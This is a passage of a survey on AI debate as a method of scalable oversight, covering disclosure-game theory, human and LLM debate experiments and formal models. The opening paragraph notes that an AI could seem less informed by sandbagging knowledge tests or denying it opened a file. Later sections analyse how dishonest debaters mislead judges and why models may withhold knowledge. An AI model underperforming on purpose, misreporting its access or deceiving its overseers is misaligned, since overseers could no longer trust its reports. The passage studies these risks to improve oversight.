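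Doubt about whether the advantage exists is more dangerous. Suppose the judge thinks the party has evidence half the time, when it actually does 99% of the time. The judge still values silence at 0.41, so the party hides any evidence of a lower value and stays silent in 42% of cases. The true value in those cases averages only 0.21. A party therefore benefits from seeming less informed than it is, and an AI system could do this by deliberately underperforming on tests of its knowledge or by denying that it had opened a file. Access logs would help because they can make a claim such as "I never looked" verifiable.

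### Silence from both sides

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, add a challenger who wants the judge's estimate to be low. The party has evidence with probability q₁ and the challenger with probability q₂, and neither knows whether the other has any. The party shows only values above the judge's estimate after silence, and the challenger shows only values below it. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the estimate t after both stay silent satisfies

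t/(1 − t) = √((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂))

| Chance that the party has evidence | Value of silence with no rival | Rival has evidence 50% of the time | Rival has evidence 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

When both sides are equally likely to have evidence, the judge learns nothing about the value from their silence. Otherwise, their silence counts against the side that was more likely to have it.

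How much a rival helps depends on the judge. Suppose a party has evidence 99% of the time, and we measure the judge's average squared error as a share of what it would be with no evidence. With no rival, a judge who knows the probabilities and reasons correctly has an error of 3.3%. Adding a rival who has evidence half the time reduces it only to 3.1%. For a naive judge who always values silence at 0.5, the same rival cuts the error from 50.5% to 25.5%. A poorly informed rival therefore helps mainly when the judge is not sceptical enough, and even then the error remains far above that of a sceptical judge with no rival.

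The gap between the party and its rival can also affect what the party does before anyone discloses anything. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, an agent chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. The observer can't see the choice, and the agent cares only about what the observer believes the project is worth. If the observer expects the safe project, the agent can switch to the risky one, reveal a 6, and hide a 0, leaving the observer's belief at 4. This raises the observer's average belief from 4 to 4 + q₁, where q₁ is the probability that the agent has evidence of the project's value. The observer anticipates the switch, so when q₁ is at most one half, the agent chooses the risky project and receives its average value of 3. A challenger with better access to evidence than the agent makes the agent too cautious instead. The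 agent chooses efficiently only when both are equally likely to have evidence.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, complained that earlier work had not convincingly explained why a court's uncertainty should count against one particular party. Models of disclosure suggest one reason, which is that one party may have been better able to remove the uncertainty.

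In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studies an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know, so unravelling fails for the same reason as in Dye's model. In some equilibria, the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule that uses only the probabilities of the facts that determine the compensation.

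*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears the two parties with one who investigates alone. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the lone investigator is on average as well informed as the parties, because it lets the arbitrator allocate the burden of proof effectively.

A simple example shows how hearing from interested parties can reduce errors. Suppose a yes-or-no claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the plaintiff has proof 90% of the time. If it is false, the defendant has proof 50% of the time. An investigator who finds proof 70% of the time and otherwise guesses will be wrong in 15% of cases. An arbitrator who hears the parties and rejects the claim when both are silent is wrong only when the claim is true and the plaintiff lacks proof, which happens in 5% of cases.

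Here the rival gap helps the judge. If each party had proof 70% of the time, the arbitrator would be wrong in 15% of cases, the same as the investigator. But the gap helps only a judge who knows which party is more likely to have proof. If the arbitrator mistakenly puts the burden on the defendant and accepts the claim when both are silent, the error rate rises to 25%. For AI oversight, this is a reason to reject a capable model's claim when it offers no proof, provided the model would probably have had proof if the claim were true. The rule would work poorly for claims that are often true but hard to prove.

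Kartik and colleagues qualify Shin's case for adversarial procedures. In their model, each party's evidence is a separate clue to the truth. If disclosure is free, adding a second party doesn't change what the first one hides. If disclosure is costly, a party with moderately good evidence knows that the judge will underrate its case if it stays silent, but it expects the other party's evidence to move the judge back towards the truth. It therefore has less reason to disclose. This can leave the judge worse off with two opposed parties than with one. If concealment is costly instead, the effect is reversed, and an additional party always helps the judge.

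### Proving a little

A rival may be able to disprove a claim without being able to prove what is true. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, give conditions under which a judge can still reach the full truth with very little information about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that little needs to be provable when the judge knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences.

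For instance, suppose a sealed report contains a number from 0 to 100. The seller wants the judge's estimate to be high and the rival wants it to be low. Neither can prove what the number is, but if the seller states a false one, the rival can prove that it is false. The judge accepts the seller's number unless the rival disproves it, in which case the judge assumes zero. Exaggerating would therefore reduce the estimate to zero, and understating would not help the seller, so the seller states the true number and the judge learns it without proof.

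The weak point is the rival's ability to refute false claims. If the rival can disprove a false number only 90% of the time, a seller who claims 100 will be believed one time in ten, for an average estimate of 10. Lying then benefits the seller whenever the true number is below 10. At a refutation rate of 50%, it benefits the seller whenever the true number is below 50. The damage in this example grows steadily with the rival gap, without a sudden collapse, and is greatest for the worst goods.

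### Duties to disclose

Courts also try to close the information gap directly. In civil cases in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Prosecutors in criminal cases must hand over evidence that favours the accused. A comparable rule for AI debate would give the opponent the files, logs and experimental records that the first model had seen.

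Discovery can give an opponent private facts but not skill. A party that must disclose everything may also bury the important page among a million others, so the opponent formally has the evidence but may not have time to find it.

The duty also needs a penalty to enforce it. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In the Dye example with q at 0.9, a party that faces no penalty hides every value below 0.24. With a fixed fine for hiding evidence that averages 0.1, the party hides only values below about 0.15.

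Penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure when they are paid to the buyer as damages. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, considers a seller who owes damages if buyers later discover that it withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of discovery, makes the seller disclose less often. One explanation is that buyers will pay more for an asset sold in silence if they may be compensated later. If the expected damages in the example are half of what the buyer overpaid, the price after silence rises from 0.24 to 0.30, and the seller hides everything below 0.30. Hiding would stop being profitable if the expected damages exceeded the overpayment. A penalty in AI training works more like a fine, since the judge receives nothing that would make it rate silence more highly.

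### Claims nobody can check

All of these results require some hard evidence. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what an informed speaker can convey using soft claims alone. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the judge's estimate to exceed it by a fixed amount, such as 0.1. The speaker can then credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the judge responds with an estimate of 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, halfway between the two, so has no reason to prefer either message. If the speaker tried to be more precise, the judge would have to allow for exaggeration. If the speaker wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the judge learns nothing.

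The limit comes from the difference between what the speaker and the judge want, so a speaker who knew more would still face it. A debater with an assigned side is an extreme case because it wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. If a soft claim improved its chances, it would make that claim every time, and the judge would learn to ignore it. As with the machine's sealed parts, adding an opponent doesn't help if its claims are equally uncheckable and it also wants one fixed verdict. Kartik and colleagues therefore note that allowing soft claims would not change their results. Debate needs something checkable, such as a verified quotation, or questioning that draws out contradictions.

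Grossman offers another remedy for cases where nobody can verify quality, as when a doctor claims to be the best in the world. If everyone can observe a later event, payment can depend on it. For example, a client can pay a lawyer $10,000 for winning a case and only $1,000 for losing it. A warranty works similarly. Suppose a car has either a 10% or a 40% chance of breaking down, and repairs cost $1,000. A full warranty costs the seller $100 on average for the better car and $400 for the worse one, but it protects the buyer equally well in both cases, so the buyer needn't know which car it is. In Grossman's model, rational buyers expect a bad deal from a seller who offers less than a full warranty, so even a monopolist offers a full one.

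A developer could do the same with software written by an AI system by withholding part of the reward until the program has run for a month. The delay would protect the developer without revealing the program's flaws, but only against failures that appear within the month and that the system can't conceal.

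## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In most experiments on debate between people or language models, the evidence the judge can trust consists of quotations from a story. Debaters choose which passages to quote, and a computer checks each quotation against the text so that they cannot invent one. The stories usually come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For each question, researchers keep the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and assign a debater to argue for each. Both debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers, and the debaters' speeches and quotations.

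Both debaters have read the story and the judge has not, so this design has a wide judge gap and no rival gap, like the sale of the cracked machine with a fully informed rival. Good results therefore show that an informed opponent can protect a judge who hasn't read the story, but the design doesn't test what happens when one debater has read more of it than the other.

### Two early failures

In the first experiments on QuALITY, the judge could see the story briefly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. Each wrote a short argument for an assigned answer and picked up to three extracts to support it. Writers earned five times as much for persuading a judge of a wrong answer as of a right one. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story, the extracts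 and the arguments. For comparison, the same workers judged some questions with only the story and extracts, and others with only the story.

Giving judges the extracts improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both the extracts and the arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

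One possible reason was that the two arguments never responded to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added rebuttals. It used the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, against 74.8% for those who had only the story and the extracts. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that rebuttals helped.

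In both experiments, the gap between the debaters and the judge was narrower than in later work. In the first, a judge who doubted an extract could click on it and read the surrounding text, so they had less need for an opponent to point out what was missing. The debates were also very short, and the judges couldn't ask questions. Any of these differences could explain why debate failed here and succeeded later.

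### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge entirely. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations, which the judge saw highlighted. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge could also question the debaters. In the consultancy condition, one person had twice the space per turn and argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong.

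Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter and revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct, so Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

The statistical evidence for the ten-point difference is modest (p = 0.04). The consultancies also began about four months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants. However, the judges' scores show a difference in the same direction. A judge's score rose with the probability placed on the correct answer and fell slightly with each extra round. Debates between people were the only setting in which judges scored better on average than somebody who said 50-50 at the start and stopped.

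Debate and consultancy also failed in different ways. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had the key evidence but didn't use it well. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. These breakdowns cover only about two dozen mistakes in each condition, but they suggest that better debaters and more patient judges could remove many of the errors in debate, whereas a more skilful consultant would probably make consultancy worse.

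Michael and colleagues also ran sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human speakers, and debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. It was also poor at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Consultancy looked safe here because of that weakness, which an overseer can't count on in a more capable model.

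### Better model debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second step selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and answers. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one with the text.

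Selecting more persuasive drafts made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Khan and colleagues also ranked debaters of unequal skill by matching them against each other, and found that judges reached the truth more often when a higher-ranked debater argued against a copy of itself. This is encouraging for training because a developer can reward a debater for winning without knowing the right answer. But all of these models had already gone through training that favours honesty, and Khan and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for a model that is inclined to deceive.

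Human judges also had a fair sense of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. This supports Bowman's idea of letting a judge leave some debates unresolved. In the earlier experiment with human debaters, however, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

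Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains extend beyond QuALITY. They used nine sets of questions, three of which came with an article hidden from the judge. On those three, every judge model except the weakest did better with debate than unaided. Every judge did better when it could read the article than with debate.

The gains mostly disappeared on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Of four judge models, only GPT-3.5 clearly improved with debate. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself, although those debaters were no more skilled than the judge.

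Kenton and colleagues also questioned the comparison with consultancy, because debate can easily outperform a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time. When they counted only the cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen, that answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, and judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. When the model had chosen wrongly, though, judges noticed the mistake much more often with debate. An overseer who expects the model to be right nearly always might therefore get more correct verdicts from consultancy, but using consultancy in training would also reward more of the model's mistakes.

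### How much the reply matters

Debate gives the judge two advocates and also lets them answer each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these effects. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about QuALITY stories, and trained another copy as a consultant. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on earlier verdicts by people. On 433 questions, they compared four arrangements:

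| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, judged side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who can read each other's opening speeches | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate therefore came from hearing a case for each answer, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case. The other two points may not come from the replies, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, which left no chance to reply, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either their debaters were poor at refuting each other or the judge gained little from reading the refutations. The first explanation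 is plausible because the model was so small.

Training against an opponent did change how the models argued. By the end, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, and the judge's accuracy had risen by four percentage points. The consultants became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. They quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to a different judge model, the correlation between the two judges' results was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some habits that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

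### What a verified quotation proves

Khan and colleagues gave model judges transcripts with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. They warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a rival version of the story, and a judge who hadn't read the story couldn't tell. Labelling quotations as unverified isn't enough to remove this danger, since model judges sometimes believed them despite instructions not to.

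A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the text. One of Parrish and colleagues' questions is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's statement that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, which doesn't settle who the masters are.

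The best argument against the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, just as the players in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment couldn't reveal a dark pixel to show that a stroke was missing. But an opponent who has read the story could disprove the claim with a single quotation, so the opponent's failure to produce one supports it. A consultant could make the same claim, but would have no opponent to contradict it.

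This may explain why the consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, even though judges were less accurate with consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants needed more quotations because judges had no other reason to trust them, whereas a debater's claim became more credible if the opponent failed to refute it. That failure would be much weaker evidence for the claim if the opponent had read only half the story.

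### When limited checking makes the judge worse

An experiment posted on an online forum found that letting the judge check some statements directly can hurt, even if verified quotations help. The experimenter had a language model write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times. The judge hadn't read it, but could ask another model that had whether the text supported a given statement. That model could answer yes, no, or that the text didn't address the matter.

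The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. The larger judge was the same model as the debaters, and the smaller one was Llama 3 8B.

| Statements the judge could check | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge made mistakes more than four times as often when it could check one or two statements than when it could check none. Checking 20 seemed to eliminate the mistakes, but that result comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the smaller numbers of checks. Even if the dishonest side's true chance of winning each debate were 5%, it would lose all 39 about one time in seven.

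The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without checking but wrong with it. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes followed a misleading check on the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the body had paid but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The checking model answered no, and this weakened the honest debater's case. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and treated the confirmation as support for that debater's conclusion.

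Relying on a single check can make a good judge little better than chance. Most of what a careful liar says is true, so suppose that 90% of the honest debater's statements would pass a check and 80% of the dishonest debater's would. The judge picks a debater at random, checks one statement, and sides with that debater if it passes and with the other if it fails. The judge will be right 90% of the time after checking the honest debater but only 20% of the time after checking the dishonest one, for an average of 55%. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds in the speaker's favour by only 9/8, and a failure halves them, so a judge that was already right 98% of the time should barely change its confidence after one check.

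The judge would usually do better to check a statement the debaters dispute, since they can't both be right about it. The judge would also need a checking tool that reliably distinguishes a false statement from one the text doesn't mention.

The larger judge's 98% accuracy without any checks is surprising, given Khan and colleagues' warning about invented stories. The debaters may have lied unconvincingly, or the correct answers may have sounded more plausible even before the debate. The results include no test in which the judge saw only the question and answers, so it isn't clear how much the debates contributed.

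### Debates with no hidden text

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published tests of debate in which nothing was hidden from the judge. The debates concerned little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The five experiments involved 507 people. In the one closest to an ordinary debate, each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, there was no real change (51.3% to 48.8%).

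The rise is smaller than it looks. The percentages imply that 53 of the 92 judges in the debate condition ended up with the right answer. Guessing would give 46 on average, and a difference of seven is well within the range of chance. The judges started below 50%, partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. A debate that only made judges doubt their first answer and guess again would have raised their accuracy to about 50%.

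Other results from the same study give somewhat better evidence that people learned something. When Carro and colleagues included people who had read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61.3% of judges were right after the debate. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74.0% were right. The combined votes of several judges, weighted by confidence, were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

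Most model judges did not become more accurate after reading a debate. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but three other commercial models showed no clear change, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. A few models did improve when the researchers first instructed them to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Those gains are hard to interpret because the researchers also told the models to change their minds if they saw strong enough reasons, so the debate may only have changed which instruction they followed.

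Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debaters had little to add, and a persuasive false argument could do more harm than good. They cite a similar result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where debate did not help on code and logic tasks when the critic had no advantage over the judge.

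### Finding evidence and judging it

Kenton and colleagues object to the whole QuALITY design because the experiments may show that judges do better when somebody finds them the right passage, and reveal little about whether argument improves their judgement. Several results support this. Extracts helped Parrish and colleagues' judges when arguments did not, and quotations alone worked best in Khan and colleagues' test. Khan and colleagues also found that extra rounds of debate didn't make model judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between one round and three. If judges benefited mainly from seeing debaters expose each other's mistakes, the later rounds should have improved their accuracy.

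The objection is largely right about debates between models, but finding evidence is harder than it implies. A dishonest consultant who has read the whole story can quote it at length and still leave out the passage that matters. An opponent who wants to win brings that passage out, even if the two sides never answer each other. To do the same, a neutral search tool would need to be told which passage to look for. A judge can also go beyond retrieved evidence by treating an opponent's silence as a reason to accept a claim that no passage could prove. The best evidence that judges make this inference comes from Michael and colleagues' debates, where skilled people argued at length and the judge could question them.

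The objection is more serious when the debaters are more skilled than the judge. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A quotation tool would not have helped, because the judge already had everything it needed on the page and couldn't use it.

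The hidden-text results are therefore most relevant to an overseer whose main problem is a mass of unread records, such as the logs of a long experiment. Even then, the records may be far longer than a 5,000-word story, and debaters with the same documents can end up knowing different things because they have found different pages.

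## Formal models of debaters who know different things

In all of the hidden-text experiments, both debaters saw the same amount of the story. A mathematical model can vary what each debater knows. In an early model of debate, however, both debaters have complete knowledge, and the judge can still reach the wrong conclusion.

### A debate about switches

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list, while the judge knows only how likely each possible list is. The correct answer to the question is a number that depends on the features. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge forms an estimate from the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to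 that estimate wins. The model leaves out lies about individual features, since the judge could check a feature and punish a false report. Kovařík and Carey define the debate error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one.

Suppose the features are switches, each equally likely to be on or off. The question is whether an odd number of three particular switches are on, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. This function is called an exclusive-or. The judge's estimate stays at 0.5 until the judge has seen all three switches, because even one unseen switch is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

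Suppose all three switches are on, so the right answer is 1, and each debater may reveal two features. If an honest debater reveals two of the three switches and its opponent reveals only irrelevant ones, the judge's estimate stays at 0.5, and an opponent who answered 0.5 wins. Both debaters therefore do best to answer 0.5, so the debate error is 0.5 even though both know the truth. If each could reveal three features, the honest debater could show all three switches, and the error would fall to zero. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate of this kind reaches the truth whenever each debater can reveal as many features as the answer depends on. If each can reveal one fewer, the average error can be as high as 0.5.

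The judge may also be confident and wrong. If each switch had a 1% chance of being on, but all three were on, the judge would first estimate a 3% chance of an odd total. That estimate would rise to 98% after the first switch was revealed, fall to 1% after the second and reach 100% after the third. In longer debates of this type, the result depends on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the order of the speakers as a test, since if the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The test would not detect the failure with switches that are equally likely to be on or off, because the estimate is 50% in either order.

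### Evidence that adds up

Many questions are less fragile than this. When the features are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, and both debaters do best to reveal their strongest evidence. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, ten facts favour the true answer, four favour the false one, and each fact doubles the odds for its side. All fourteen facts together would put the odds at 64 to 1 for the truth. If each debater can reveal only three facts, the facts cancel out and the odds stay even. If each can reveal six, the dishonest debater runs out after four and the judge ends at 4 to 1 for the truth. If each can reveal ten, the judge reaches 64 to 1.

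If the honest debater has found only three of its ten facts, the judge would end at 2 to 1 in favour of the false answer, however long the debate lasted. Kovařík and Carey list debaters with imperfect information as a natural extension of their model, but don't analyse it.

Missing facts also make it harder to answer distractions. In another of their examples, a dishonest debater reveals a fact that looks damaging until the honest debater reveals a second one that explains it. For instance, a payment may look like a bribe to anyone who hasn't seen the contract behind it. When both debaters are fully informed, the honest one can answer each distraction, but each answer uses up a turn, and enough distractions can exhaust the judge's patience. An honest debater who has never seen the contract can't explain the payment at all.

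The judge in this model is also more naive than it needs to be, because it ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing what to reveal. Suppose the question is whether all ten parts of a machine work, and each part is equally likely to work or not. After seeing nine working parts, this judge would still put the chance that all ten work at one half. A judge who also considered that a fully informed opponent had not revealed a broken part would be convinced much sooner.

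### An opponent who has missed a few switches

Kovařík and Carey think debate will probably need claims about many features at once, which their simple model doesn't allow. Such claims would solve the problem with the switches. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether an odd number of 1,024 switches are on. They can halve the dispute repeatedly, as with the prime numbers, by stating whether the number is odd or even in each half of the row. After ten splits they disagree about a single switch, and the judge looks at it.

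The method extends to an opponent who hasn't seen every switch. A fully informed debater who lies about the total must misstate at least one switch to keep its story consistent, so it picks one that its opponent hasn't seen. If only one switch is unseen, the opponent can steer every split towards it, and the judge's inspection will expose the lie. If two are unseen, the opponent has to guess and catches the lie half the time. With ten, it catches the lie one time in ten, although it has seen 99% of the switches.

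For a question like this, the number of facts the opponent lacks matters much more than the share of facts it has. The judge can compensate by inspecting more switches, but must inspect all ten to be certain of catching the lie. An opponent with none of the private evidence can do only what the judge could do alone with enough time. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) can therefore treat such an opponent and the judge as a single checker.

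### What private knowledge could add

Young asks how much two debaters with different knowledge could gain by pooling it. In this geometric model, an answer is an arrow of length 1, and its score is the distance it reaches in an ideal direction. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer at right angles to the ideal scores 0. A debater's knowledge determines the directions in which its arrows can point. K is the highest score either debater can reach alone.

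For example, suppose the ideal arrow reaches 0.6 to the east and 0.6 to the north, and the rest of its length points straight up. One model can point only east or west, so its best score is 0.6. The other can point only north or south, so the part of the ideal arrow that lies in the directions it adds has length 0.6. Young calls this length the private information value, written η (eta).

Because the new directions are at right angles to the old ones, Pythagoras' theorem gives the best score the two models can reach together as √(K² + η²). The debate advantage is the improvement over the better model alone:

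√(K² + η²) − K

If K and η are both 0.6, the combined score is about 0.85 and the advantage is about 0.25. If η is only 0.1, the combined score is 0.608 and the advantage is about 0.008. Six times as much private information therefore gives about thirty times the advantage. When η is small, the advantage is roughly η²/(2K), so Young concludes that a small difference in knowledge would rarely justify a debate.

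The formula has no sudden jump, although Young describes the change from small to large advantages as a phase transition. The formula also limits the advantage, which conflicts with Young's claim that it "grows without bound" as the models' knowledge diverges. The ideal arrow has length 1, so the combined score can't exceed 1 and the advantage can't exceed 1 − K. When K is 0.6, debate can add at most 0.4. In the symmetrical case on which Young bases the claim, η equals K multiplied by the tangent of half the angle between the two models' knowledge. At the maximum angle of 90 degrees, η equals K, so the advantage is about 41% of K.

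The advantage doesn't always shrink as models become more alike. Suppose one model can point only along a line one degree north of east, the other only along a line one degree south of east, and the ideal direction is due north. Each model scores less than 0.02 alone. Together they score 1, because subtracting the second direction from the first leaves one that points due north. The result assumes that debate combines their knowledge perfectly and without effort, so two nearly identical models would be unlikely to gain this much from a real debate.

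### When only one side has private knowledge

Young classifies useful knowledge as shared when both models have it, one-sided when only one does, and compositional when the best answer requires knowledge from both. For example, the best treatment plan might depend on one model's knowledge of a drug and the other's knowledge of the patient.

The formula doesn't work as intended for one-sided knowledge, because it gives an advantage of zero. It compares the pair with the better model working alone, and if only one model has private knowledge, that model can already reach the best score by itself. Young's example of a one-sided case avoids this result only because it gives each model private knowledge. The ideal direction lies halfway between a direction only model A knows and one only model B knows, so each model scores about 0.71 alone and they score 1 together. Young states that A will reveal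 the best answer in this debate, but A can't express that answer because half of it lies in B's private direction.

An opponent can still be useful when the advantage is zero. For the sale of the cracked machine, the formula gives zero whether the rival has tested all ten parts or none, because the judge in this model can't be deceived. Young acknowledges that real judges are imperfect and open to manipulation, but leaves that problem for later work.

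### Rewards for holding back

Debaters may also choose not to pool what they know. Young models this as a game in which each model either contributes its private knowledge or plays safe by holding it back. Suppose the payoffs to each model are as follows, where the bonus stands for the incentive to compete:

| | Other model contributes | Other model holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 10 | 2 |
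| Hold back | 6 + bonus | 6 + bonus |

The models choose in turn. With a bonus of 3, a model that has seen the other contribute gets 10 by contributing too and 9 by holding back, so both contribute. With a bonus of 5, it gets 11 by holding back, so the second model holds back whatever the first does. The first model then does best by holding back too, and the quality of the answer falls from 10 to 6. The threshold is a bonus of 4, the difference between what the models get by cooperating and what each can safely get alone.

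This threshold is sharp, but it follows from payoffs that Young assumes rather than derives from η. It also depends on the models choosing in turn. If they chose at the same time, both might hold back even with no bonus, because a model that contributes alone gets only 2.

More importantly, the bonus in this game rewards holding back, whereas a debate rewards whoever persuades the judge. If the judge instead gave the bonus only to a model that contributed when the other did not, contributing alone would pay 2 plus the bonus, and holding back would pay 6. A bonus above 4 would then make contributing the better choice whatever the other model did. A strong reward for winning can therefore bring out private knowledge or suppress it, depending on what the judge rewards.

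In research on prediction markets, the incentive to withhold information follows from how people are paid. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes two people who each flip a coin and then predict whether exactly one coin landed heads (the exclusive-or of the results). Each sees only their own coin, so both put the chance at 50%. They agree immediately, although their two results together determine the answer.

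If Ann and Ben were in this position under Hanson's rule, both would have reason to wait, as in the earlier example with two coins. If b is 100, whoever announces a coin first earns nothing, and the other earns 69.3.

The incentive reverses when their information overlaps. Suppose the question has two equally likely answers, and Ann and Ben each have an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Whoever reveals their clue first earns 19.3 on average, and the other earns 12.6, so both want to speak first. Chen and Waggoner (*Informational Substitutes*, 2017) prove more general versions of both results. Traders rush to reveal information when each piece makes the others less valuable, and delay as long as possible when each piece makes the others more valuable. Chen and Waggoner also show that a designer can't always remove the incentive to delay by choosing a different scoring rule.

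This is a problem for Young's compositional debates, because when people are each paid for their own contribution, they have the most reason to hold back the information that is worth most when combined. A developer could instead reward both debaters for the final answer, but the debaters would then have less reason to expose each other's mistakes.

### Whether models pool what they know

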